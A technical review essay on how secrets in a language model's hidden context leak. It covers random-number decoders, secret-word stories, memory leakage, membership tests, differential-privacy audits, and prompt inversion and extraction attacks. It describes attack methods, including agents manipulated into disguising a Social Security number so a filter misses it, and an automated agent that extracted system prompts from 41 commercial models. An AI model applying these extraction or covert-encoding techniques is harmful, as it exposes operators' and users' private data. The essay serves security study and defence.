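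The near-perfect scores for two digits may also be partly due to overlap between the training and test values. A later experiment kept ten of the 100 numbers out of training. A decoder then got 70% of digits right for Gemini Pro, 43% for Opus, 42% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Sonnet, compared with 10% for guessing. Part of the drop may come from scoring one decoder instead of the best of several, and ten numbers are a small sample. Still, Sonnet's fall from 98.5% to about chance suggests that its decoders had mostly learned to recognize particular numbers. Overlap can't explain the 82% for Opus's four-digit secrets, because the team kept the training and test values separate for that test.

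Recovery was also much lower when the prompt contained other numbers. With three more four-digit numbers in the context, decoders recovered 1.4% of Opus's secrets and 2.3% of Gemini Pro's. The extra numbers may not be the only reason for the drop, since this test used different decoders from the test that reached 82%. A recovery rate of 1.4% is still 140 times better than guessing, or 7.1 bits of min-entropy leakage.

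Requests for lists or grids of random numbers leaked the most. Decoders recovered no detectable information about two-digit secrets from recipes, quizzes or paragraphs full of statistics. But a separate test with 178 real user messages and one-digit secrets found leakage in all six models that were still available. The team deleted every digit from the replies before decoding, so the decoders could use only wording, style and length. In 80 test cases, the best decoder recovered 79% of the secrets for Flash-Lite, 61% for Opus and 26% for GPT-5.4 nano, compared with 10% for guessing.

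### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

The team's explanation is that a model avoids writing the number it has to protect, and the decoder detects the gap. Suppose a model has written 500 random two-digit numbers over several replies, and was equally likely to write any value except the secret, which it never writes. The secret will be missing from the list, along with fewer than one other value on average. Real models write some numbers more often than others, so the attacker first has to train the decoder to learn the model's habits.

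This can't be the whole explanation for longer secrets. A list of 500 four-digit numbers rules out at most 500 of the 10,000 candidates. If the model avoided only 7312, the attacker would get almost no hint that the first digit is 7, because 999 other numbers also start with 7. The first digit would be the hardest to recover, yet in the experiments it was the easiest. The models must also be changing how often they write other numbers that resemble the secret.

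Some of the best evidence for avoidance comes from prompts that contained several numbers but protected only one. Opus wrote the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini Pro never wrote it. The decoders' guesses matched the unprotected numbers no more often than chance.

The team also scored how strongly each of the eight models avoids its secret. The rank correlation between avoidance and leakage was 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leaky models in this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, but three models are too few for that to be evidence of a relationship. Opus avoided its secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more.

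The wording of the secrecy instruction made a large difference for some models. For Opus, a decoder got 64% of digits right under a long formal policy, 43% under the standard instruction and 5% under a one-line request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini Pro stayed between 66% and 71% under every wording. So a more forceful instruction can make a secret easier to recover. However, the team trained these decoders only on replies under the standard instruction, so they would have missed it if Opus leaked in some other way under the one-line request. Still, Opus also hardly avoided the number under the casual wordings, which fits the team's explanation.

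Another test used OLMo-3-32B-Think, whose developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training. The remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret was 2.91 bits after the first stage, when the model had only learned to predict text, and 1.37 bits at the end. The researchers take this as a sign that models leak more as they get better at following instructions. However, the model already leaked at least 3.7 bits after the first stage, which is hard to attribute to instruction following.

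A newer experiment also suggests that avoidance explains only part of the leakage. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) planted four-digit PINs in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and asked it for lists of ten random even numbers. The attacker has a copy of the model, so no decoder is necessary. For each candidate PIN, the attacker calculates how likely the model would have been to write the observed lists, then picks the PIN with the highest likelihood.

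With about 20 lists per PIN, this method recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly and ranked 36 among its top five guesses. A 48% success rate corresponds to about 12.2 bits of min-entropy leakage. Bhardwaj and colleagues had removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Without that filter, about 2% of lists contained the PIN. A random list would contain a given even number only 0.2% of the time and would never contain an odd one, so this model seems to favor its secret rather than avoid it.

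Stricter instructions had the opposite effect here, reducing leakage. In an easier test, where the attacker chose between four PINs and no PIN, the attacker's accuracy fell from 79% under the default instruction to 60% when the prompt said not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44% when it warned of a leakage audit (chance was 20%). These instructions may have helped because, unlike a longer secrecy policy, they address indirect leakage. Small models may also respond differently.

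Other work has found that forbidding a concept can pull a model toward it or away from it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that an instruction not to mention something can make a model more likely to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal states, where a forbidden concept was easier to detect than an absent one but harder than one the prompt mentioned openly. The direction hardly matters for measuring leakage, because a decoder can learn to use any difference between the replies under two secrets.

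### Secret words and personal memories

*Can You Keep a Secret?* tests secrets that have a meaning. The researchers gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked each for a short story. No story contained its secret word. A model, usually the one that wrote the stories, then read two with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word, so guessing scores 50%.

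| Model | Correct when the writer must not mention or hint at the word | Correct when the writer must avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The low scores in the last column are also leaks. A reader who always chose the other story would score 91% for GPT-5.4, if they knew which instruction the writer had. Sonnet's stories show how this happens. Under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room.

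Each percentage in the table comes from about 420 comparisons, made by pairing only 15 stories per model in every possible way. Because the comparisons reuse the same stories, they are not independent, and the results are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. A score of 42% or 45% could easily be due to chance, but a score of 79% or 9% is much less likely to be.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In the Gemma 3 family, leakage rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion.

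The short jokes that leaked nothing hardly varied. Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 secrets. Similarly, when Bhardwaj and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for random numbers from 1 to 10, it wrote nearly identical lists every time, and the attacker did no better than chance. An operator can therefore prevent leaks from any question that can be answered with a fixed reply.

The researchers also tried giving the writer a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. This worked well for Llama 4. Readers' accuracy on the real secret fell to 51%, and they identified the decoy 71% of the time. The decoy did not work for Sonnet. Opus and DeepSeek were in between, with accuracy drops of 16 to 19 percentage points.

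*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tests a setting closer to real products. Some assistants store facts about a user, such as a health condition or a recent bereavement, and add them to the context of every conversation. The researchers put random selections of 15 such memories into Opus's context, gave it everyday writing tasks, and trained a decoder to tell whether a given memory was present. The decoder detected 64% of the memories that were present and falsely reported 32% of those that weren't. A language model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8% and falsely reported 2.4%.

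The gap is smaller when both have to keep false alarms at 2.4%, where the decoder detects 14%. In one success, the decoder inferred from an email about productivity at work that the context included a memory of reading two books about adoption, which the email never mentioned. All the memories came from a single user profile, so the exact rates may not carry over to other people.

The same team also deliberately attacked personal-assistant agents that held a random nine-digit Social Security number. The attacker's messages made the agent disguise the number inside harmless-looking replies. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini Pro, while about 350 direct requests to each model recovered nothing. An ordinary text filter would have caught most of the Opus trials, because Opus also wrote the number out openly in 69 of them, but none of the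 Gemini trials.

### Leaks through visible reasoning

If a service displays a model's reasoning or returns it to the user's software, the attacker's transcript should include that reasoning, which can leak far more than the answer does.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, planted a password and some confidential information in the system prompt, with an instruction not to repeat either while reasoning. Qwen 3 14B leaked this material in its reasoning about 88% of the time, but leaked the password in only 0.1% of its answers. Training the model to follow instructions while it reasons cut the leak rate in its reasoning to about 10%, but its score on a set of math problems fell from 45% to 28%.

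Instructions alone do not seem to prevent leaks. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) placed three invented personal records in a system prompt and tested four families of reasoning models. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of replies leaked protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

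Reasoning can also make a refusal more informative. Otroshi Shahreza asked Qwen3 32B whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning on, the model refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal triples the odds that the person has a diagnosis.

*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared requests for personal data with and without step-by-step reasoning. Across six models and 11 kinds of data, the average leak rate rose from 52.3% without reasoning to 86.3% with it. The increase varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 went from 17% to 64%, while Mixtral, an open-weight model, was already at 92% without reasoning and had little room to rise. The figures cover older models, direct requests and word-for-word copies. The two kinds of request also differed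 in wording, so reasoning may not explain the whole increase.

### From random digits to ordinary instructions

A random number works well as a test secret because no harmless reply needs it, so if the replies depend on it at all, the leakage is unintended. But even a very high extraction rate is weak evidence about other kinds of secrets. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, got 296 of 363 models to disclose a random code. They counted only exact copies of the code as leaks, and they caution that the same models might behave differently when protecting meaningful information.

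Most of what operators put in a prompt is meant to affect the replies. An assistant could leak nothing about a random number and still reveal a shop's refund ceiling by answering customers' questions correctly. In an extreme case, Otroshi Shahreza found that Gemma 4 31B almost never copied a protected record into its answer, but 96% of the time it correctly told users whether another person was older than them. A test with random digits wouldn't detect this kind of leak, because the assistant doesn't need the digits to do its work.

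Tests that plant random digits can also exaggerate the risk to other parts of the prompt. The decoders in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* have to know how many digits the secret has, and they choose from a fixed set of values, which a paragraph about handling complaints doesn't have. The prompt also has to label the value as secret, and most instructions about tone or tools aren't labeled that way. A model's score on one kind of secret also doesn't predict its score on another. GPT-5.4 leaked nearly every two-digit number, but readers couldn't match its stories to their secret words when it had the ordinary secrecy instruction.

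An operator can get more relevant figures by planting the kind of secret that the real prompt contains. To test the refund ceiling, the operator would make 16 copies of the shop's actual prompt, one for each possible ceiling, and run each copy with the questions customers ask.

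## Reading membership tests as leakage

Sometimes the fact to protect is whether the hidden context contains a particular text. A company that suspects a rival of copying its system prompt wants to know whether the rival's assistant uses it. If a medical assistant keeps example cases in its context, finding one patient's notes among them could reveal a diagnosis. A membership inference test takes a candidate text and uses the assistant's replies to decide whether that text is in the hidden context.

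A membership test has a yes-or-no answer, so it can reveal at most 1 bit, however long the text is. Recovering text that the attacker has never seen is a different task, and a defense can stop one without stopping the other. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) hid a marker of 64 random hexadecimal digits among the examples in a model's prompt and attacked it in two ways. One attack tried to make the model print the examples, but a filter that used GPT-5 to check each reply for leaked examples stopped it every time. The other supplied the marker and had the model answer with one of two one-character labels, depending on whether the marker was present. It succeeded every time despite the same filter, because the labels contain no text from the prompt.

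The marker holds 256 bits. Someone who already has a copy learns 1 bit from the label, while someone without a copy would need about 2^255 such questions, on average, to find it. The difference is smaller when there are few candidates, as with the 16 refund ceilings. Successful membership inference is therefore most worrying when attackers already have the text or can list a few candidates for it.

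### From error rates to bits

A test's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the text present in which the result is positive. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases without the text in which the result is positive anyway. Suppose the text is equally likely to be present or absent, and the attacker goes by the result. The attacker is then right with probability

$$V=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TPR}+\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

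The test's advantage, A, is TPR − FPR. The test raises the guessing probability from 1/2 to 1/2 + A/2, a factor of 1 + A, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂(1 + A). This is also the maximal leakage of the yes/no result for any prior, since the column maxima, TPR and 1 − FPR, sum to 1 + A.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested for stored personal facts in Claude Opus 4.6's context. This memory test had a true-positive rate of 0.638 and an advantage of 0.319, so its false-positive rate was also 0.319. At even prior odds, the attacker is right 66% of the time, and the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 1.319, or 0.40 bits.

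Mutual information gives a much smaller figure. If h(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x, then

$$I=h\!\left(\tfrac{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{FPR}}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big[h(\mathrm{TPR})+h(\mathrm{FPR})\big]=0.9987-0.9238\approx 0.07\text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information and min-entropy leakage differ here because entropy barely falls when someone moves from 50% to 66% certainty. A positive result doubles the odds that the memory is present, making the attacker 67% sure of it, and a negative result makes them 65% sure that it is absent. In both cases, more than 0.9 bits of uncertainty remain. For a small advantage A, mutual information is about 0.72A² and min-entropy leakage is about 1.44A, so halving the advantage halves min-entropy leakage but cuts mutual information to a quarter.

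Neither figure reflects whether a test's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. Consider two invented tests with an advantage of 0.3. The first has a true-positive rate of 65% and a false-positive rate of 35%, and the second has rates of 30% and 0%. If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, both tests have a min-entropy leakage of 0.38 bits, but a positive result leaves the attacker only 65% sure with the first test and certain with the second. If just one person in 100 has a record in the context, a positive result from the first test means only a 1.8% chance of presence, while one from the second is still proof.

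For this reason, testers should also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. The memory test's stricter threshold detects 14% of memories with a 2.4% false-alarm rate. Its advantage is 0.12, but a positive result multiplies the odds by 5.8 instead of 2.

### Comparing replies from two prompts

A permutation test can check whether a service is using a prompt that the tester already has. Levin and colleagues devised this version in 2025 to detect stolen prompts, and Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to detect providers who quietly change a prompt to slant a model's answers. It works as follows:

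1. Ask the service a set of questions, several times each. Ask a copy of the same model, running the candidate prompt, the same questions the same number of times.
2. Convert every reply into an embedding, average the embeddings from each source, and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. For each question, mix the replies from both sources, divide them at random into two equal groups, and measure the similarity again.
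4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as the original or lower.
5. If the p-value is below 0.05, conclude that the prompts differ.

If the prompts are the same, it doesn't matter which source a reply came from, so the similarity before shuffling should look like the similarities after shuffling. Shuffling within each question prevents differences between questions from affecting the result.

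Kröger and Barkett tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, using five open-ended questions per experiment. Some prompt pairs were identical, and in others one prompt gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory. Overall, the test detected 444 of 454 changed prompts (97.8%) and gave 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs (2.6%). The advantage is 0.95, which corresponds to 0.97 bits of min-entropy leakage about whether the prompts match.

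These comparisons were fairly easy because every changed prompt gave the model a new belief. All 37 changes detected in Grok 4 came from repeated tests of the same altered prompt. But Levin and colleagues found that the test can detect even spelling mistakes in a prompt. This sensitivity is a drawback for a company looking for copies, since a rival who lightly edits a stolen prompt will appear to have a different one. An update to the underlying model could have the same effect.

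The test can also only reject a match, not confirm one. A high p-value means the test found too little evidence of a difference, which could be because the prompts are identical or because the tester collected too few replies.

### Checking one reply against a no-prompt baseline

PromptKeeper, the 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues, is a test for operators. It checks each reply before the user sees it and asks whether the model could plausibly have written it without the hidden instruction. The test reduces a reply to one number, the average log-probability of its tokens given the prompt p, the query q and the earlier tokens:

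$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\log \Pr[r_l\mid p,q,r_1,\dots,r_{l-1}].$$

Before launch, the operator collects one set of replies that the model writes without the prompt, and another that it writes with the prompt in place, in response to a query designed to make it leak. The operator fits a bell curve to the values of M in each set. For a live reply, the test divides the height of the "leak" curve at M by the height of the "no prompt" curve and lets the reply through only if the ratio is below a threshold. The operator sets this threshold so that 5% of leaking replies would pass. If a reply fails, the model writes a new one under a bland dummy prompt, so the user doesn't see a telltale refusal.

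The 5% is therefore a target for missed leaks, and it holds only if real leaks resemble those in the second set. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the test's actual error rates. They measured how well attacks worked with the defense on, using 79 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store. The figures below are word overlap between the true prompt and what the attacker obtained, on a scale from 0 to 100:

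| Attack | Model | No defense | PromptKeeper | Model has no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 extraction queries, scored separately | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 59.2 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| 64 replies to ordinary questions, combined | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6 | 24.5 | 22.0 |
| | Mistral 7B | 37.2 | 27.8 | 21.5 |

The last column shows what an attacker achieves when there is nothing to leak. Against extraction queries, PromptKeeper came very close to this baseline. Against ordinary questions, about a fifth of the attack's gain remained for Llama and two-fifths for Mistral. This is likely because the test checks replies one at a time, so 64 replies that each look harmless can still reveal a lot together.

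Later tests use more replies and need less access to the model. PromptKeeper requires token probabilities for the whole reply, which many commercial services don't provide. The permutation test and the decoders in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* need only text. The results from those decoders also suggest that PromptKeeper could miss some leaks, though nobody seems to have tested this. A list of numbers that omits the secret one may have an ordinary average log-probability, and would then pass PromptKeeper's test.

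### Testing for retrieved examples

Some services choose part of the hidden context again for each query. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies a service that answers questions about a document the user supplies. The service has a private store of example documents, each with a question and its answer, and adds to the prompt the example most similar to the user's document. The attacker has a document, a question and the right answer, and wants to know whether they are in the store.

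Retrieval helps the attacker because the service can find the stored copy from only part of the document. Kulkarni and colleagues' simpler attack sends the question with the first word of the document, then with the first two words, and so on. If the document is in the store, the model may answer correctly from very little text, because retrieval has already put the full document, including the answer, in the prompt. If not, the model should say that it lacks information. The score is the sum of each reply's similarity to the right answer, with the i-th reply weighted by 1/i so that early successes count most.

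In the other attack, the attacker asks the service to predict the next word after each opening fragment. The attacker also runs a small reference model locally to learn how the similarity between the predicted and true words relates to the true word's probability. The attacker then uses this relationship to estimate the probabilities that the service doesn't reveal.

Both attacks can need about one query per word of the document, and the documents had up to 500 words. To make the test harder, Kulkarni and colleagues gave the attacker only a paraphrase. These are their results for 1,000 documents from SQuADShifts, a collection of encyclopedia, news, forum and shopping texts:

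| Attack | Target model | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Gemma 2B | 0.88 | 8.5% | 74.8% |
| Answers only | Gemma 2B | 0.79 | 15.5% | 48.4% |
| Reference model | Gemma 7B | 0.90 | 19.7% | 75.8% |
| Answers only | Gemma 7B | 0.57 | 2.3% | 15.5% |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen document from the store scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For Gemma 2B, the reference-model attack is clearly better by AUC and at a false-positive rate of 10%, but the answers-only attack finds nearly twice as many documents at a rate of 1%. An attacker who needs to be sure about a few documents would therefore choose the answers-only attack.

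The service can limit the reference-model attack by refusing requests for a single word of output. Kulkarni and colleagues tested only small open-weight models that always output the most likely next word, with one retrieved example per prompt. Larger models with random sampling may behave differently.

### What ε means, and how a test bounds it

Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single record can change a system's outputs much. Let C₁ and C₀ be two contexts that differ in one record, and let M(C) be the system's randomized output for context C. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

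$$\Pr[M(C_1)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(C_0)\in O]+\delta.$$

The parameter δ is a small allowance for failures, often around 0.00001. If δ is zero, no output can multiply the odds that a record is present by more than e^ε.

A membership test's error rates put a lower bound on ε. Take O to be every output that produces a positive result. Its probability is TPR when the record is present and FPR when it is absent. Then swap the two contexts and take O to be every output that produces a negative result. The definition gives

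$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta,\qquad 1-\mathrm{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{TPR})+\delta,$$

and solving both for ε gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\max\left\{\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}},\;\ln\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}-\delta}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}\right\}.$$

If δ is negligible and the measured rates are exact, the memory test's default threshold implies that ε is at least ln 2, or 0.69. The strict threshold raises this bound to ln(0.14/0.024), or 1.76, despite its smaller advantage, because ε depends on the most revealing outputs rather than the average.

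The inequalities also limit how well any test can do. With δ at zero, the advantage can't exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which gives these limits at even odds:

| ε | Highest chance of guessing right | Highest min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.07 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.55 bits |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.82 bits |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.97 bits |
| 8 | 99.97% | 1.00 bits |

So a guarantee of ε = 8 allows near certainty about a record that had even odds of being present. It still limits what can be inferred about a record that was unlikely to be present, because it keeps odds of one in a million from rising above about one in 335.

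### Auditing a claimed ε

Some systems that answer from private examples in the prompt add random noise to their outputs to satisfy a stated privacy limit, ε. Choi and colleagues built ContextLeak to check how much these systems actually leak. In each run, there was a 50% chance that they replaced one of the 20 examples with a marker. The system split the examples into ten groups, got the model's answer for each group, and combined the answers with noise. The auditor then guessed from the result whether the marker was present. Choi and colleagues tested two ways of combining answers, noisy votes and noisy averages of embeddings, with Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4.1 on four datasets. Most results come from 100 runs.

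Xia, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *SnapAudit*, found a cheaper way to collect trials. They recorded 10,000 outputs before the noise step and then simulated 400,000 noisy trials from them, which required no more calls to the model. Their audit used Llama 3.1 8B, and their figures are lower bounds with 95% confidence:

| Stated ε | Choi and colleagues, range over models and datasets | Xia and colleagues, noisy votes | Xia and colleagues, noisy embeddings |
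|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54–0.87 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.91–1.23 | 1.92 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.41–1.72 | 3.93 | 2.81 |
| 8 | 1.95–2.16 | 7.88 | 5.61 |
| No noise | 2.18–2.81 | – | – |

The ε measured in ContextLeak rises with the stated ε, but at a stated ε of 8 it is only about a quarter as large. Choi and colleagues suspect that the theory overstates the leakage because dividing the examples into groups partly hides the marker even without noise. With a single group, their measurement closely matched the theory.

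Grouping may well explain the low figures in the last row, but the gap at ε = 8 has a simpler explanation. Choi and colleagues used the formula above with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%. The systems add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and the outputs that make ε as large as 8 are so rare that a test with that false-positive rate can't isolate them. If δ is 0.00001 and the noise is only just strong enough for ε = 8, the best possible test at that rate has a true-positive rate of about 65%, and the formula gives ln 6.5, or 1.87. ContextLeak's figures are slightly higher than this, perhaps because Choi and colleagues used a larger δ or tuned the thresholds on the same runs.

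Xia and colleagues avoid this problem for Gaussian noise by estimating the distance between the two bell curves from the error rates and calculating ε from that distance. A gap remains for embeddings because a perfect audit needs two replies with exactly opposite embeddings, and the best pair they found was 1.5 apart, out of a possible 2.

For other kinds of noise, the number of trials limits how large an ε the audit can confirm. If a test makes no mistakes in 100 runs with the marker and 100 without, the true error rates could still be about 3%, so the audit can't confirm an ε above roughly 3.5. Even with 50,000 model calls, Xia and colleagues could confirm an ε of only 8.3 for a non-Gaussian system with a stated ε of 16.

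An audit can also expose a false guarantee. Xia and colleagues measured an ε of 17.3 in a system that claimed 16, a discrepancy that arose because a standard formula for the amount of noise fails when ε is large. Another system also claimed 16, but its measured ε was about 25 when there was only one group, because of a mathematical error in the noise calculation.

### Repeated queries and failed tests

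All these audits measure one query at a time, but an attacker can combine the results of many. When the prior odds are even, the optimal attack in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* amounts to applying Bayes' rule to each reply in turn.

With one result from the memory test, the attacker is right 66% of the time. If the test's errors were independent from one reply to the next, that would rise to 84% with nine results and 95% with 25. Real replies share some of the same errors, so accuracy is likely to rise more slowly.

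More queries don't help an attacker who combines the replies badly. On a collection of news articles, Kulkarni and colleagues' answers-only attack on Gemma 2B had an AUC of 0.72 with the first 5% of fragments and 0.89 with all of them. On SQuADShifts with Gemma 7B, the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.57. The extra replies can't have removed any information, so the attack's fixed weights must have let noise outweigh the useful replies.

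A failed test is weak evidence of safety. The answers-only attack was barely better than chance against Gemma 7B, yet the reference-model attack on the same model and documents had an AUC of 0.90. When Choi and colleagues audited Llama 3.1 8B, their guesses were right at most 53% of the time, even with no noise. They suggest that small models don't follow instructions well enough for the audit to work. But Xia and colleagues used a different marker and question, and measured almost the full stated ε on the same model.

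A small test can also miss leakage by chance. If an attacker guesses right in 50 runs out of 100, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 60%. This is consistent with an advantage of 0.2, or 0.26 bits of min-entropy leakage per query. The result applies only to the text tested. Choi and colleagues chose random markers because a model can easily tell them apart from the rest of its context, and they warn that tests on typical examples can miss unusual records that leak much more.

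## Reading prompt reconstructions as leakage

Attackers can recover the text of a hidden instruction in two ways. In direct extraction, they persuade the model to state or describe its prompt. In inversion, they infer the prompt from replies that never state it. One attack on PromptKeeper, for example, combined 64 answers to ordinary questions. A filter that compares replies with the prompt can catch many direct extractions, but the replies used for inversion look like normal use.

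The attacker ends up with a reconstruction that resembles the true prompt to some degree. Researchers usually score this resemblance with text-similarity measures, which don't convert into bits and can be badly misleading.

### Inversion from token probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a list of D numbers, its final hidden state h. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. V is usually much larger than D. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, but its hidden state probably has about 4,600 numbers.

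Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this gap to compress the probabilities without losing information. If w_i is the matrix row for token i, and k is any fixed token, then

$$\log p_i-\log p_k=(w_i-w_k)\cdot h.$$

The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels out, so each difference is a linear function of h. About D of these differences therefore determine h up to a fixed linear transformation, and h determines all V probabilities.

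Their method, PILS, collects the compressed lists over several steps of a reply. A second language model, the inverter, reads them and writes out its guess at the prompt. The table shows how many user prompts it recovered word for word from Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Steps in training | Steps in the test | General instructions | Coding requests | Assistant conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
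| 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With a single step, PILS did about as well on general instructions as the best earlier method that used all the probabilities (23.4%). The improvement therefore comes from the extra steps, which compression makes practical. The beginning of a reply may depend on only part of the prompt, and chat models tend to paraphrase the rest as they go. In one example, the inverter couldn't recover the word "afraid" until Llama wrote "fear". The second and third rows use the same inverter, so the jump from 23% to 57% on coding requests comes entirely from the longer output.

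The attack takes many queries against a commercial service, because services that return any probabilities usually return only a few, and the attacker has to work out each of the others with several queries. For a model the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 64 steps would require almost 300,000 values. An operator can block this by removing the setting that lets users make particular tokens more or less likely. The inverter also has to match the model. When Nazir and colleagues used one trained on Llama 2 to attack Mistral 7B, it did much worse than an inverter that reads only text.

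PILS reconstructed system prompts far less accurately than general instructions. Its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100, was 79.4 on general instructions but 7.7 and 10.8 on two collections of system prompts. Nazir and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages models from revealing system prompts. But the inverter had also been trained only on user prompts, and retraining part of it on just 50 system prompts raised the score on the second collection from 10.8 to 16.4. An attacker with thousands of examples would probably do better.

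### Inversion from text alone

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, propose that a model that can turn prompts into replies already contains much of what it needs to work backwards from replies to prompts. They train a small encoder to convert replies into vectors, which they feed to an unmodified copy of the target model, and the copy writes out the prompt. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt, so that random differences between replies matter less. It then trains on pairs of replies and prompts. They had 15,000 system prompts for training.

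The attacker needs the model's weights but sees only text from the service itself. This is realistic when a product runs on an open-weight model. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| | User prompts | System prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the attacker sees per prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Recovered word for word | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| BLEU | 41.8 | 24.3 |
| Embedding similarity (out of 100) | 82.1 | 92.8 |
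| Score from a model judge (out of 100) | 74.5 | 94.2 |

System prompts are much harder to recover than user prompts by the first two measures, and easier by the last two. The system prompts were longer, which makes a perfect copy less likely, but the attacker also had eight replies to work from. GPT-3.5 wrote all of the system prompts from descriptions of real products, so they may resemble one another more than prompts by different developers would.

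Raising the temperature, which makes replies more random, did little to stop the attack. When Ye and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 2.0, the share of user prompts recovered exactly fell from 6.9% to 4.6%. They also point out that if two prompts, such as "1+1" and "3-1", produce the same replies, no inverter can determine from the replies which one the model received.

A newer method needs neither weights nor probabilities. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. For training data, they have the target model continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reverse the results. After further training on 400 real prompts, the backwards model starts from the end of a single reply and writes back through it until it has produced a prompt.

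Their tests used 100 user prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens each, and no system prompts. They report an exact-match score of 64.8 out of 100 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17 for Llama 2 7B. For PILS, exact match is the percentage of prompts recovered in full, but it can't mean that here. A perfect copy would also score 100 for token overlap, so the average overlap must be at least as high as the percentage of perfect copies, and it was only 63.6 for Qwen and 12 for Llama. The method therefore recovered at most 64% of Qwen's prompts and 12% of Llama's in full. It clearly recovers some prompts almost perfectly, but the published averages don't show how many.

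Suhail and colleagues also gave the reconstructed prompts back to Qwen and compared the new replies with the originals. The embedding similarity was 88 out of 100. This check is useful when the secret is what a prompt makes the model do.

A poor reconstruction is weak evidence that little has leaked. Suhail and colleagues describe research suggesting that different prompts always give a model different hidden states. If so, the probabilities from a single step, reported precisely enough, identify the prompt. The rise from 24% to 51% with PILS would then reflect better recovery of the available information rather than an increase in it.

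### Getting the model to state its prompt

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated direct extraction with an AI agent that chooses among 28 tactics, half for single messages and half for longer conversations. The agent favors tactics that have worked so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In January 2026 they ran it against 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts on each, and reported success on all of them. One direct request was enough for 33 of the models.

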